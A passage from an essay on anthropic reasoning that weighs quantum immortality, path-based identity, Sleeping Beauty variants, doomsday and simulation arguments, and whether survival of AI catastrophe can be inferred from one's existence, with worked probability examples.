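The 5.3% comes from a small version of the doomsday argument. An evening makes up a larger share of the man's observer-moments if few mornings follow, so finding himself in one is evidence that he guessed wrong. Every entry in the bedtime column is far below 93.4%. A follower of SIA agrees with the luck view while the man is brushing his teeth before bed, but with the ordinary update once he has woken.

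All of this assumes that a heavier branch contains more of an observer. The forum post *Duplication versus probability* doubts this because nothing in the theory seems to make conscious experience flow preferentially into heavier branches. The post admits that this is puzzling, since the world we see behaves exactly as if weight were probability. SIA also gives 10% if the sleeper counts as one observer, however many branches he wakes in.

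### Copies of copies

Turchin devised path-based identity as a reply to Miller's puzzle. He uses it to explain why the number of survivors under a right guess should be irrelevant to a man who may have guessed wrong. On this view, your chance of becoming some later person depends on the route that leads from you to them. On the alternative, state-based view, you should count yourself as any of the people who now exist in the right state.

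Copying shows how simple counting differs from following the paths. You fall asleep, and a machine makes a copy of you, B, then a copy of B, called C. Three people wake with your memories, and simple counting gives you a 1/3 chance of being each one. If you follow the paths, the first copying gives you a 1/2 chance of remaining the original and a 1/2 chance of being B. The second splits B's half equally between B and C, so you have a 1/2 chance of being the original and a 1/4 chance of being each copy. A commenter on *the iless eye*, a forum post about duplicated people, makes the same claim about Joe, who remains 50% likely to be the original after somebody copies his copy. The gap grows quickly with more copies. If the machine makes ten copies of you at once, Miller and Turchin give you a 1/10 chance of being each, but if it makes each copy from the one before, your chance of being the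 last is 1/1,024.

The sleeper's credence splits at the guess, with 90% going to the guess being wrong. The number of versions of him that wake if the guess is right doesn't change that split. A commenter under the post thinks probability works this way everywhere else. If a coin flip decides whether you get a ball from a bag with one red ball or from a bag with 1,000 blue ones, you expect red with probability 1/2, because the number of balls in each bag doesn't affect the coin.

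Turchin has two objections to his own invention. The first is that it needs what he calls a hidden variable. The odds of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 depend on the order in which the machine made the copies, so nobody could work them out by examining the three people afterwards, even atom by atom. So if path-based identity is right, a mind is more than the computation it is running, and something else has to travel along the path. Turchin suggests this could be qualia (the felt qualities of experience), quantum continuity or a soul.

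The commenter replies that the order of copying is an ordinary physical fact about the past, which Laplace's demon, the imaginary being who knows every physical fact, would know. Turchin himself notes that the art world identifies a painting by its provenance. The reply seems right, but it leaves a harder problem. All three people wake up with the same memories, and each gives a probability of 1/2 to being the original, when only one in three is. After a hundred runs there are 300 such people and 100 originals. The commenter would say that the person who goes to sleep is not a random draw from the 300, so counting them is the wrong test. But the three who wake up have no other way to check their odds, and the person who goes to sleep had the same problem on waking that morning.

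Turchin's second objection is that merging copies lets you manipulate the odds. Suppose that the original and B will wake in a red room and C in a green one, but the machine merges B with the original before anyone wakes. Two people remain, but on the path view the chance of waking in red is 1/2 + 1/4, or 3/4. If waking in red wins $100 and waking in green loses $100, anyone who enters the machine can expect, from their own point of view, to make money.

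The commenter sees nothing wrong with this. The chance of red would also have been 3/4 if the operator had put B in a second red room, with no merging. More of the paths lead to red because someone built the experiment that way. The trick in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, where a person tries to win a lottery by copying himself if his ticket comes up, would be disturbing, but path-based identity blocks it. Copies made after a win can only divide the small chance of winning among themselves. People who count by state can try to block the trick by denying that two identical copies have more weight than one. Yudkowsky doubts that this helps, because each copy could look at a slightly different scene and stop being identical.

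Turchin also compares the copying case with Sleeping Beauty, where a halfer splits her credence the same way: 1/2 for waking on Monday after heads and 1/4 for each of the two wakings after tails. The commenter points out that Beauty goes through both wakings if the coin lands tails, whereas nobody is both B and C. So the person who goes to sleep has a 25% chance of losing an arm if the experimenter plans to cut off C's, but Beauty has a 50% chance if he plans to cut off hers before the Tuesday waking.

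The machine reproduces the π puzzle exactly if it switches B off before anyone wakes. Turchin says the chances then become 2/3 for red and 1/3 for green, which you get by removing B and rescaling the others together. The commenter says they remain 1/2 for red and 1/4 for green, with a 1/4 chance of being B. If you also believe in quantum immortality, that last 1/4 becomes the chance of being B and finding that the machine has failed to switch you off.

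### A failed execution

That last answer is a problem for the luck view, because the same commenter applies it to the coins. Quantum immortality, if it does anything, acts at the moment of death. When the sleeper guesses wrong, nothing protects him until somebody comes to kill him, and the coins have already landed by then. The threat to his life did not change the coins, just as it did not change the digit of π. He should therefore expect at least one tail, followed by an execution that fails.

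Turchin answers that a branch with seven heads always exists, and that it has far more weight than the branches where the killing fails. Suppose the method fails once in a million times. Given a wrong guess, 1/128 of the weight survives through the coins and about a millionth through a failed execution, so more than 99.98% of the surviving weight has seven heads. The commenter replies that this compares the final outcomes by their weight, which is what the believer in luck refused to do when the question was about π. If he follows the path step by step, he reaches the tails first with probability 127/128, and the guarantee can rescue him only from there:

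right guess: 10%

wrong guess, saved by seven heads: 0.7%

wrong guess, saved by a failed execution: 89.3%

On these figures he still gives his guess a 10% probability, so the objection doesn't support the ordinary update. But he should expect a worse kind of luck, since someone who survives an execution may be badly hurt and may face another. Similarly, the doomer should expect a world where AI killed nearly everyone but failed to kill her, which *Quantum Immortality and AI Risk* calls random survival, rather than a world that narrowly avoided disaster.

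The objection also shows how much the answer depends on when the guarantee of survival takes effect, even if the branch weights stay the same. Suppose the sleeper picks his digit with a ten-sided quantum die, so that right and wrong guesses both occur in branches from the same evening. If he rescales all his surviving branches from before the roll, the chance that he guesses right is 93.4%. If he rescales after the roll, the chance is 10%, and he should expect the coins to save him if he guessed wrong. If he rescales after the coins land, the chance is still 10%, but if he guessed wrong and the coins went against him, he should expect the killing to fail.

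The believer in luck gives different answers at bedtime and at midnight. At bedtime he is 90.1% confident of seven heads. Suppose a noise wakes him at midnight, after the coins have landed but before anyone has looked at them. The coins are now as settled as π, so by the reasoning that applied to π he should give seven heads a probability of 1/128. He could insist on the bedtime answer because that is when he is asking the question, but his probability would still have changed when he had learned only that the coins had landed, which he knew at bedtime would happen by midnight.

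*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* considers only deaths that happen at the moment of branching, so that no interval separates the two. Its example is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space expands at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path without warning. The preprint adds that physics may not always settle whether there is an interval. If a bubble starts five billion light-years away, we might count as being on a doomed branch from that moment, or only when it reaches us. Miller's sleeper clearly does have an interval, because his coins land before his killer comes.

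## The case that longer lives are likelier to be yours

A believer in quantum immortality has to decide when the guarantee of survival takes effect. The sleeper should expect a failed execution if it takes effect only when the killer comes, but should expect to pick the right digit if it takes effect before he rolls his quantum die. The forum post *timeless quantum immortality* instead applies the guarantee to a whole life at once. Its author gives the example, in the comments, of a ten-minute walk through a bowling alley. If the guarantee acts only at the last instant, someone might throw a ball straight up, try to catch it with his face and find it stops just short of killing him. If it acts on the ten minutes as a whole, he will almost certainly have an uneventful walk, because that is by far the most probable way to survive. The author applies this to his entire future and writes, "I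 expect to live forever but I don't expect to get lucky."

A commenter objected that the proponent's future, seen from outside time, contains a great many lives that end, and that he can leave them out only by returning to the survivor's point of view. After a long exchange about physics, the proponent conceded that his version fails unless consciousness makes quantum outcomes definite, which he thought unlikely.

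Turchin counts short lives but gives them less weight than long ones. He claims that you are more likely to have been born in a world where life extension arrives in your lifetime and alignment is easy, a view he calls generalised quantum immortality. Ordinary quantum immortality implies only that you will keep living, perhaps ageing forever without being able to die. On the generalised version, medicine will probably advance in time to prevent that endless ageing.

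In an exchange with King under Miller and Turchin's post, Turchin conceded that a simple Bayesian update "does not support this", and King asked why not. But King's formula applies only to someone who has learned S or assumes it. Turchin's claim is about a person who knows only that she is alive now, so he needs another reason to treat her birth as evidence for worlds where she will live long.

Turchin's reason is timeline selection. He uses "measure" to mean the amount of existence an observer has, and of two identical observers, you are more likely to be the one with more measure. He borrows Yudkowsky's picture of flat creatures whose different thicknesses represent their measure. Since measure accumulates over time, an observer who lives longer has more in total. If you are drawn from whole lives, you are therefore more likely to get a long one, and Turchin proposes that you don't then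 correct for your present age.

### Eighty years or a thousand

Suppose you are 40, and the medical evidence makes it equally likely that you will live for 80 years or for 1,000. First ignore your age and treat the present year as a random draw from all the years you might live through. The long life offers 1,000 of them and the short life 80, so:

P(long life) = 1,000 / (1,000 + 80) = 92.6%

Now take your age into account. The year you spend aged 40 is one in 1,000 of the long life's years, but one in 80 of the short life's:

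long life: 0.926 × 1/1,000 = 0.000926

short life: 0.074 × 1/80 = 0.000926

The two are equal, so you are back at 50%. Your credence in the long life rose because it has more years, then fell back because each of those years is a smaller part of the whole.

If you skip the weighting and only take account of your age, you get a third answer:

long life: 0.5 × 1/1,000 = 0.0005

short life: 0.5 × 1/80 = 0.00625

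The long life now has a probability of 7.4%. This is a personal version of the doomsday argument, in which being only 40 is evidence that you won't live another 960 years. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, applies the argument to the human species, comparing a total of 200 billion humans, past and future, with a total of 200 trillion. Someone who is initially 95% confident of the larger total becomes 98% confident of the smaller one after considering that she is roughly the 60 billionth human. Olum's paper, *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, cancels this shift in the same way as above, since a long-lived species also contains more people you might have been.

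| What you do | Credence in the 1,000-year life |
|---|---|
| Neither weight by length nor correct for age | 50% |
| Weight by length, then correct for age | 50% |
| Correct for age only (personal doomsday argument) | 7.4% |
| Weight by length only (timeline selection) | 92.6% |

Timeline selection would raise Ada's confidence in F too, even if she had no particular expectation of surviving. Suppose she lives to 540 if she survives the next 500 years and to 80 if she does not. If F is true, she has an even chance of each, so her average lifespan is 310 years. If F is false, it is barely over 80. Weighting each case by her average lifespan raises the probability of F from 10% to 30%.

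If surviving meant living to 10,000 instead, F would rise to 87%, and if it meant living to a million, to 99.7%. The laboratory evidence is the same in each case. If she gives any credence to a promise of more years, the added years can make up for almost any weakness in the evidence that she will live them.

Turchin concludes from this reasoning that each person's history has an attractor, the future self with the greatest measure of any she could become. That self might have merged with a superintelligent AI, and he speculates that such an AI could increase its measure by cooperating across branches. The "transcendental advantage" is a life's tendency to move towards that future, a tendency only the person living that life could notice. Turchin compares this with the anthropic principle, on which neutron stars, Jupiter and all of biological evolution were necessary for anyone to exist and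 ask about them. The comparison is limited, because people who reason from the anthropic principle start from observers who certainly exist, whereas nobody has yet observed the being Ada might become.

### Staying at two thirds on Monday

Refusing to correct for age needs a defence, and Turchin looks for one in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A thirder gives tails a credence of 2/3 on waking and returns to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Turchin considers a Beauty who makes only the first update and stays at 2/3 on Monday. He reasons that the Monday and Tuesday wakings after tails are not independent events. Beauty goes through both if the coin lands tails, so learning that it is Monday does not rule out tails. Likewise, both the 80-year life and the 1,000-year life include a year at age 40.

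A commenter replies that such a Beauty will lose all her money. The experimenters wake her on Monday either way, so they can wait until Monday evening to toss the coin. Suppose they tell her it is Monday and, before the toss, offer her a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin lands tails. At a credence of 2/3, the ticket is worth about 67 cents to her, so she will pay 60 cents for it. If they repeat this every week for 100 weeks, she spends $60 and collects about $50. She also has to believe that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet is more likely to land tails than heads.

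Betting at 2/3 does pay when she can bet at every waking, because she wins twice after tails and loses once after heads. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) examines a Beauty who can bet on tails at even money on Sunday and again each time she wakes. To maximise her average winnings, she should stake everything every time, but this leaves her with either eight times her money or nothing, and over many repetitions she is certain to end up with nothing. To make her money grow as fast as possible in the long run, she should stake nothing on Sunday and a third of what she has at each waking, which is what any gambler with a credence of 2/3 would stake. But if she knows she can bet only on Mondays, she should stake nothing.

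The first update is also easier to defend in the many-worlds version of the problem, where a quantum measurement replaces the coin. *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014) argues that the three wakings are then on an equal footing and should get equal credence. That puts tails at 2/3 on waking and at 1/2 given that it is Monday, since the two Monday wakings also get equal credence.

Turchin's argument about independence seems to prove too much. If the two tails wakings are really one event, Beauty's credence in tails should have stayed at 1/2. She cannot consistently count them as two only when doing so raises that credence.

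The idea is more consistent if put as a lottery that hands out whole lives, with each life's chance proportional to its length. Learning that your life includes a fortieth year would then give you no evidence about which life you got, and 92.6% would be correct. But this requires such a lottery, or something in nature that works like one. In the example, the medical evidence gave each life an even chance, which contradicts a lottery weighted by length. Turchin himself says it is still unclear how the measure would move back in time. He also mentions that the future could add to the number of people in a person's present position through simulated copies of her earlier life.

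The credence of 92.6% is accurate in one sense. Suppose 1,000 people live for 80 years and another 1,000 live for 1,000 years, and all of them say throughout their lives that they are 92.6% confident of having the long life. Between them they live 1,080,000 years, of which 1,000,000, or 92.6%, belong to people with long lives. But 920,000 of those years come after the age of 80, when anyone still alive already knows that she has a long life. Before 80, when the question is still open, as it is for a 40-year-old, half the people are right.

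### The surprise of being young

Someone who lives forever spends 80 years at ordinary ages and infinitely many years beyond them. A moment drawn at random from her life has zero probability of falling in the first 80 years, but it is certain to fall there if she dies by 80. Mallah (2009) argues in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* that anyone who finds herself at an ordinary age should therefore conclude that she will not live forever. Her age is also strong evidence against a life that is finite but very long. For the 1,000-year life, the Bayes factor is 12.5 in favour of the shorter one, which is how the personal doomsday argument lowers the probability of the longer life from 50% to 7.4%.

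Tegmark had made a similar point in a comment that Mallah quotes, saying that if the argument for immortality were flawless, he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet". He accepts the guarantee of survival for a quantum gun that kills instantly, but thinks it doesn't apply to ordinary dying, in which awareness fades gradually. Mallah answers that if someone fades away in one branch, this doesn't help the fully conscious versions of her in other branches, whose total weight keeps shrinking either way.

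One might object that even an immortal is young at first, and would be wrong to use Mallah's reasoning then. Mallah accepts this, but replies that the moments when immortals are young make up a vanishingly small share of all the moments in which anyone could reason this way.

The forum discussion *looking for answers about quantum immortality* gives believers in plain quantum immortality a better answer, which is that the later moments of your life exist but most are "extremely thin". Turchin compares reaching 100 to surviving ten rounds of Russian roulette at even odds, a chance of about 1 in 1,000, and reaching 140 to surviving thirty rounds, a chance of about 1 in a billion. If each moment counts by its branch weight, the years after 100 add almost nothing to the total, however long they go on. You should then expect to find yourself at an ordinary age, as you do. Mallah allows for a dwindling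 tail of this kind, but says it isn't immortality in any meaningful sense.

This answer doesn't help timeline selection, because it works only if long lives carry little weight, and Turchin needs them to carry a lot. In a world where medicine stops ageing, Ada's branches keep most of their weight for centuries, so most of her moments come long after forty. The forum discussion makes an exception for this kind of case, on the grounds that a lawful process such as cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) could carry a significant part of the weight into the future. But a favourable world is one that has such a process, so Ada's youth is surprising again in that world and counts against F. She can offset this by weighting long lives more heavily at the start, but that returns her to the ordinary estimate. To get a higher estimate, she has to treat her age as no evidence at all,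 as Beauty did with Monday.

Her date of birth raises a similar problem. If long lives are likelier to be yours, you should expect to have been born after somebody had perfected the technology, since that is presumably when most people who live for 1,000 years will be born. *Timeless quantum immortality* suggests that a universe with a ready-made immortal culture would be more complicated and therefore less probable. One commenter could not see why it would be. Another thought the idea might work if older universes carried a large enough complexity penalty, but considered the argument flawed. It is hard to see where such a penalty would come from, since a universe in which the technology is about to arrive will soon be a universe that has it.

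### Signs that help is on its way

The idea behind the future anthropic shadow is that if a timeline is more likely to be yours the longer it lasts, yours probably contains the events that will keep you alive, and some of them may already have happened. Miller and Turchin credit the writer gwern with their main example, a war over Taiwan that causes a chip shortage. A Twitter user they quote adds that cryptocurrency miners had already caused a shortage of graphics chips and that the pandemic had disrupted supply chains. If AI would otherwise kill everyone, each of these events might be part of why you survive.

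Turchin calls this a reversed doomsday argument, because its conclusion is that you live in the world best suited to survival. He also describes a "logical" shadow, consisting of signs that the underlying facts are favourable, such as diminishing returns from AI research or an alignment method that works better than anyone expected.

In the discussion that embee started, Turchin contrasts the future anthropic shadow with plain quantum immortality. Under the future anthropic shadow, you are more likely to live in a world where alignment is easy or AI spares people for some other reason, whereas under plain quantum immortality you are alone on an Earth full of hostile robots that keep failing to kill you. His October 2025 sequel, *Quantum Immortality and AI Risk*, adds a pause in AI development to the favourable signs, but is mostly about what to expect if the catastrophe has already begun.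 He suggests that you would then probably see about half of humanity survive at first, since you are more likely to belong to a large group of survivors than to a small one, though the group might shrink quickly after that. Which future to expect depends on his view of identity. Following paths implies that you will be the lonely survivor, while counting states implies a world where AI was never dangerous.

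How much should a chip shortage raise your confidence that the shadow exists? Somebody who believes in it expects events in proportion to how often they occur among survivors, and somebody who does not expects them at their ordinary rate. The Bayes factor is therefore:

P(event given S) / P(event) = P(S given event) / P(S)

Suppose a shortage has a 20% chance of happening for ordinary commercial reasons, and your chance of survival is 30% with it and 10% without it. Your overall chance of survival is then 14%, so a shortage favours the shadow by a Bayes factor of 0.30/0.14, or about 2.1. If your credence in the shadow was 1%, a shortage should raise it to about 2%. If no shortage comes, the factor is 0.10/0.14, or about 0.7, and your credence should fall.

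The factor is at most one divided by the event's ordinary probability. For an event with a 20% chance of happening anyway, the factor is at most 5, and for one with an 80% chance it is at most 1.25, even if nobody could survive without the event. Chip shortages, export controls and international tension have many ordinary causes, so none of them can be strong evidence.

Helpful events are also easy to pick out afterwards. If ten separate things could slow AI down and each has a 20% chance, at least one of them will happen 89% of the time, even if nobody's future survival makes any of them more likely. The calculation should therefore also include the ones that didn't happen.

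The chip shortage already looked like a doubtful example in 2024, when Turchin himself noted that Nvidia seemed likely to produce 3 million H100 processors that year. He still thought the risk of a war over Taiwan was high, and he took recent swarms of earthquakes as a sign that a natural disaster might hold AI back. But if the earthquakes count as evidence for the shadow, the 3 million processors should count as evidence against it.

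### Choosing a card that is already on top

If there were a future anthropic shadow, the number of later observers would affect what you should expect now. Bostrom explored the consequences in three stories about Adam and Eve, the first two humans. In each, they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants, and they use SSA with every human in the reference class.

In the first story, a serpent tells Adam and Eve not to worry about pregnancy. Their position as the first two people would be astonishing if Eve conceived and billions of people followed, but unsurprising if she didn't and they were the only two people ever to live. The ordinary chance of pregnancy is about one half, but under SSA it falls to less than one in a billion.

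In the second, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, an event that ordinarily has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Suppose that if they have a child, two billion people will live in total. The chance of being among the first two is then one in a billion if no deer comes, and 1 if one does. This Bayes factor of a billion raises the odds of a deer from 1 to 9,999 to about 100,000 to 1, so by this reasoning Adam can expect the deer to come.

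The third story is the most similar to the case of the sleeper and his digit. Adam has shuffled a pack of cards. Eve then decides that she wants the queen of spades to be on top, and they resolve to have a child unless it is. They can now be almost certain of finding the queen there, although the order of the cards was settled before Eve thought of it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a similar case in which a device will destroy humanity if an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and secure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. Given our early place in history, the digit then seems almost certain to be even, which means the device will destroy humanity.

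Bostrom denies that this gives Adam magical powers. Adam has good reason to expect the deer, given SSA and what he knows, but he would almost certainly be wrong. An observer who knew the same facts about deer but was outside Adam's reference class would still put the chance at 1 in 10,000. Adam's resolution is at most a sign that a deer is coming, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, and it does not cause the deer to come. Bostrom adds that we should not distrust a method just because it misleads two people in such an unusual position.

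Some readers of *timeless quantum immortality* tried something of the kind. One resolved to toss four quantum coins and, unless they all came up heads, to toss more and memorise the sequence, so that he would split into hundreds of versions with different memories. If that made such futures unlikely to be his, he should expect to see four heads. He called a friend to announce the experiment and then lost his nerve. Another user tried it with ten random digits and then with twenty, and had to memorise the digits both times. The ordinary chance of missing four heads twice in a row is 88%, so this is very weak evidence, and anyone who counts observers by branch weight would have expected the same result.

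Adam's foresight comes from correcting for his place in history without first giving more weight to the larger population. Timeline selection makes the opposite omission, so its foresight points the other way. Suppose Ada's doctor will give her a treatment that extends her life to 1,000 years, but only if the top card of a shuffled pack is the queen of spades. Otherwise she will live to 80. The ordinary chance of the queen is 1 in 52, or 1.9%. Weighting by length gives:

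P(queen) = 1,000 / (1,000 + 51 × 80) = 19.7%

With a treatment that lasts 100,000 years, she can be 96% sure of the queen. She could be just as sure of the three of clubs if she had named that card instead. If she also takes into account that she is 40, the chance returns to 1 in 52, however long the treatment lasts.

Bostrom defends Adam's reasoning on the grounds that Adam was one of the first two humans, and people in ordinary positions might still do well by reasoning as he did. This defence doesn't work for Ada, because her position is ordinary. Everybody who lives to an old age is 40 first, and if 5,200 people of that age made the same arrangement with their doctors, only about 100 of them would turn over the right card.

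## Futures that would contain people in your present position

Ada's age cancelled the gain from a longer life because she is forty only once, however long she lives. It would not cancel the gain if the longer future also contained other people with exactly her memories and evidence, each believing that she was Ada at forty. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, Ada dies at eighty and nobody like her lives again. In the other, her distant descendants recreate her fortieth year nine times, so ten people live through it. All ten are forty, so if Ada follows SIA, she gives the second future odds of 10 to 1, or 90.9%, even after taking her age into account.

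Ada's credence moves away from 50% only if nothing she knows distinguishes her from the others. If each of the ten could see the true date on a calendar, the original would know she was the original, and her credence would return to 50%. A follower of SSA whose reference class contains only people with Ada's evidence stays at 50% throughout, because every member of that class is forty in either future.

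### One life in an infinite past

The extra people might all be the same person, living again with no memory of earlier lives. Huemer (2021) argues in *Existence Is Evidence of Immortality* that if the past is infinite, your being alive now shows that people can live more than once.

Huemer's argument starts from a theorem by Henri Poincaré. Roughly, a physical system that stays within a limited range of states will, given infinite time, return as close as you like to its present state, infinitely often. If the universe behaves like this, it will one day contain people as similar to you as you like, whom Huemer calls your Poincaré clones. A clone could be you on what he calls a Permissive theory of persons, which allows the conditions for being you to occur more than once. A Restrictive theory rules this out, perhaps because a person has to follow an unbroken path through space and time.

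Now suppose that a Restrictive theory is true and the past is infinite. How likely was it, before you took account of being alive, that your one life would fall in this century? Huemer sees no reason to expect it now rather than in any earlier century. If the probability were 1%, each of the last 200 centuries would also have at least 1%. You can live in only one of them, so the probabilities add up, to at least 200%. A probability of 0.1% fails in the same way over 2,000 centuries, and only zero avoids the problem. On a Permissive theory, earlier lives do not stop you from living now, so the probability can be above zero. Call it p:

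P(Restrictive given that you are alive now) = P(Restrictive) × 0 / [P(Restrictive) × 0 + P(Permissive) × p] = 0

You should now be certain that one of the Permissive theories is true, however little credence you gave them at the start. If the conditions for being you can recur, they will recur infinitely often in an infinite future.

Huemer compares this to being kidnapped by one of two demons. The first tosses a coin ten times and releases you only if every toss lands heads. The second does the same with infinitely many tosses. If you are released, you can be sure that it was the first demon, although your chance of being released by him was only 1 in 1,024.

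The infinite past is a large assumption, since on the standard Big Bang theory time began about 14 billion years ago. Huemer finds a first moment as hard to make sense of as an edge of space, and notes that some cosmologists propose an endless cycle of big bangs. He also objects that, on the standard theory, the universe began in an extremely improbable state. If we may assume such a state without explanation, he argues, we might as well assume that the universe began in 1950, with dinosaur bones and false memories already in place.

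Even if the argument works, it does little to answer Ada's question. The returns it predicts could be unimaginably far apart, and they would happen whether or not researchers learn to stop ageing in her lifetime. So they are no reason to raise F.

### Which century is this one?

Täljedal (2020), in *A Note on Huemer's Claim to Immortality*, objects that Huemer confuses a probability of zero with an infinitely small one. Anything that lasts for a finite time occupies an infinitely small share of eternity, so if an infinitely small probability meant impossibility, nothing could exist unless it existed forever. But the comparison between theories doesn't need an exact zero. If the evidence has an infinitely small probability on one theory and an ordinary positive probability on the other, you would still be all but certain of the second. Täljedal's other objection is more serious. A person who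 lives infinitely often, with gaps, occupies an infinite part of an infinite time, and the ratio of the two is undefined, so it is not obvious that p is positive, as Huemer's argument requires.

Jäger accepts that premise but finds a different gap in the argument. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, of which either one or ten win. The organiser picks a winning ticket at random and tells you its number, 34. Ticket 34 was ten times as likely to win if there were ten winners. But with ten winners, the organiser had only a 1 in 10 chance of picking 34 if it won, whereas with one winner he was certain to pick it. The probability that he would announce 34 was therefore 1 in 100 either way, so you have learned nothing about the number of winners.

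A finite version of Huemer's case works the same way. Suppose the universe lasts 100 centuries, and you live in either one of them or ten. Take the century you find yourself in:

one life: P(you live in it) × P(it is now, given that you do) = 1/100 × 1 = 1/100

ten lives: P(you live in it) × P(it is now, given that you do) = 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100

The same cancellation removed the gain from Ada's thousand-year life. Huemer counted the first factor in each line and left out the second. If you instead picked a century at random from a complete register of everyone who ever lives, and found your name there, you would have good evidence of many lives, because your choice of century would not depend on whether you were alive in it.

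McCutcheon (2020), in *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality*, denies that the evidence favours either theory even before this correction. "I exist now" is true whenever anyone thinks it, so it has a probability of 1 whichever theory of persons is correct. Huemer answers such objections by arguing that your existence is plainly evidence that your parents were not infertile, although you never doubted that you exist. McCutcheon replies that parents' fertility differs from one person to another but whether people can live twice does not, so there is no selection among the people who ask.

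McCutcheon illustrates his view with an immortal who sleeps through most of eternity while a machine prints letters. Whenever it prints a C, she wakes, sees the next letter, forgets it and goes back to sleep. On theory A, one letter in a thousand is a C, and an E follows a third of the time. On theory B, one letter in a million is a C, and an E follows two thirds of the time. The theories start out equally likely, and she wakes and sees an E. McCutcheon concludes that theory B now has a probability of 2/3, because it predicts that a larger share of her observations are Es. Someone who counts how many Es she sees over the same stretch of printing would favour theory A by 500 to 1, because she wakes much more often if it is true. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions from the number of lives has to count in the second way.

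### Beauty in another century

Thirders in the Sleeping Beauty problem already count this way. Jäger's calculation against Huemer assumed that "I am alive now" is equally probable whether you have one life or ten, but a thirder who treats waking as evidence should say that it is more probable with ten. Jäger uses this to build a better argument for reincarnation, though it works for fewer people.

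God creates a universe with an infinite past and future, then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Beauty lives in exactly one century. If it lands tails, she lives in infinitely many, with no first or last. In each life, God tells her the rules, but not how the coin landed or which centuries were planned for her. Nothing else she knows distinguishes one of her possible lives from another.

Jäger gets from the original puzzle to this one in five steps:

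1. After heads, the experimenters wake Beauty on either Monday or Tuesday, and she doesn't know which they planned.
2. They create her in a laboratory when the experiment starts, so she has no Sunday to remember.
3. After tails, they kill her on Monday and reincarnate her on Tuesday, where before they only erased her memory.
4. The experiment runs for longer, with one life after heads and m lives after tails.
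5. The number of lives becomes infinite, and centuries take the place of days.

None of the first three changes seems to give Beauty a reason to change her credence of 1/3 in heads. At the fourth step, the same reasoning makes her credence in heads 1/(m + 1) for m lives, which is 1/10 for nine lives and 1/1,000 for 999. At the fifth step, it is zero. A thirder in Immortal Beauty's position should therefore be certain that she will live again.

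A halfer can reject the first step. A thirder who reaches 1/3 by revising her Sunday beliefs might reject the second, because the new Beauty has no Sunday beliefs to revise. Jäger replies that Beauty must still have some rational credence when she wakes, and that a rule that cannot supply one needs repair. The last step also assumes that nothing changes abruptly at infinity. With a finite number of lives, a low starting credence can stay low after the update. If Beauty starts with a one-in-a-million credence in reincarnation, and reincarnation would give her 1,000 lives, her credence rises to only about 0.1%.

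Beauty's reasoning does not depend on a divine coin toss. Someone who is sure that she is the only person who ever lives, but wonders whether she lives once or infinitely often, should reason in the same way. The alternative to one person with infinitely many lives could instead be infinitely many people with one life each. To test this case, Jäger adds a twin to the original experiment. If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday and her twin, who has indistinguishable memories, wakes on Tuesday in an identical room. There are two wakings either way, so even a thirder should assign heads a probability of 1/2.

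Jäger thinks we are in the second kind of case. Our beliefs about how many conscious bodies the universe contains come mainly from physics and theories of consciousness, and these hardly depend on whether two bodies can belong to the same person. So reincarnation would only change who the people in our position were, without adding more of them. Jäger allows an exception for someone who believes in a limited stock of immaterial souls, since without reincarnation there might not be enough souls for every body, but he considers this far-fetched. He concludes that for us, being alive is probably not evidence of reincarnation.

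For the same reason, a favourable future can gain credence in this way only if it contains people in Ada's position whom an unfavourable future would lack.

### Descendants who simulate their ancestors

A civilisation that survived long enough might produce people in your present position by running detailed computer simulations of its own past. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three claims is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run such simulations; civilisations that can run them hardly ever run many; or we are almost certainly living in one. The argument does not show which of the three is true. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* stresses that it also depends on premises about what future technology will be able to do.

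Adding SIA does favour one of them. Suppose Ada gives her civilisation a 10% chance of surviving. If it dies out, the world contains one person with her evidence, the original Ada. If it survives, it also runs 99 simulations that contain such a person, for a total of 100. Under SIA, the weights are:

dies out: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

survives: 0.1 × 100 = 10

Survival has 10 of the total weight of 10.9, which gives it a probability of 91.7%. Under SSA, with a reference class that contains only people with Ada's evidence, the probability of survival stays at 10%, because each hypothesis divides its own probability among the Adas it contains.

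| Ada's situation | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in a civilisation that dies out | 90% | 8.3% |
| Original, in a civilisation that survives | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Simulated by a civilisation that survived | 9.9% | 90.8% |
| Total for survival | 10% | 91.7% |
| Survival, if she learns that she is the original | 0.1% | 10% |

Under SIA, Ada's credence in survival rises only because she might be simulated. If she finds out that she is the original, it returns to exactly 10%. Under SSA the same discovery is strong evidence against survival, since only one in a hundred of the Adas in a surviving world is the original. If her reference class also includes later people who know that they live in the far future, SSA lowers her credence in survival even before she learns whether she is the original. With 900 of these people added to the surviving world, only a tenth of its people are in her position,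 and her credence falls to 1.1%.

In *The Doomsday Simulation Argument*, Aranyosi (2004) combines Bostrom's argument with the doomsday argument and concludes that we will almost certainly survive and are almost certainly not simulated. Of Bostrom's three options, that leaves only the one in which surviving civilisations run few simulations. But such civilisations would add few people in Ada's position, so she would lose the reason SIA gave her to expect survival.

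The example also fixes the number of original civilisations. When that number can vary, SIA at first favours extinction. We see no sign of aliens, so something, known as the Great Filter, must make it very rare for a star to produce a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter might act early, so that life seldom gets as far as we have, or late, so that many civilisations get this far and then fail. A late filter allows for more people at our stage, so SIA favours it. Xu credits this reasoning to Katja Grace, among others, and argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* that simulations reverse it. If an expanding civilisation would simulate a trillion people in our apparent situation for every real one in a galaxy of failed civilisations, SIA favours the expanding civilisation by a trillion to one.

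Xu does not endorse SIA and considers only what follows from it. Here too, the reversal applies only to someone who might be simulated. If Ada sets that possibility aside, the extra simulated people are irrelevant to her, and SIA again predicts a late filter.

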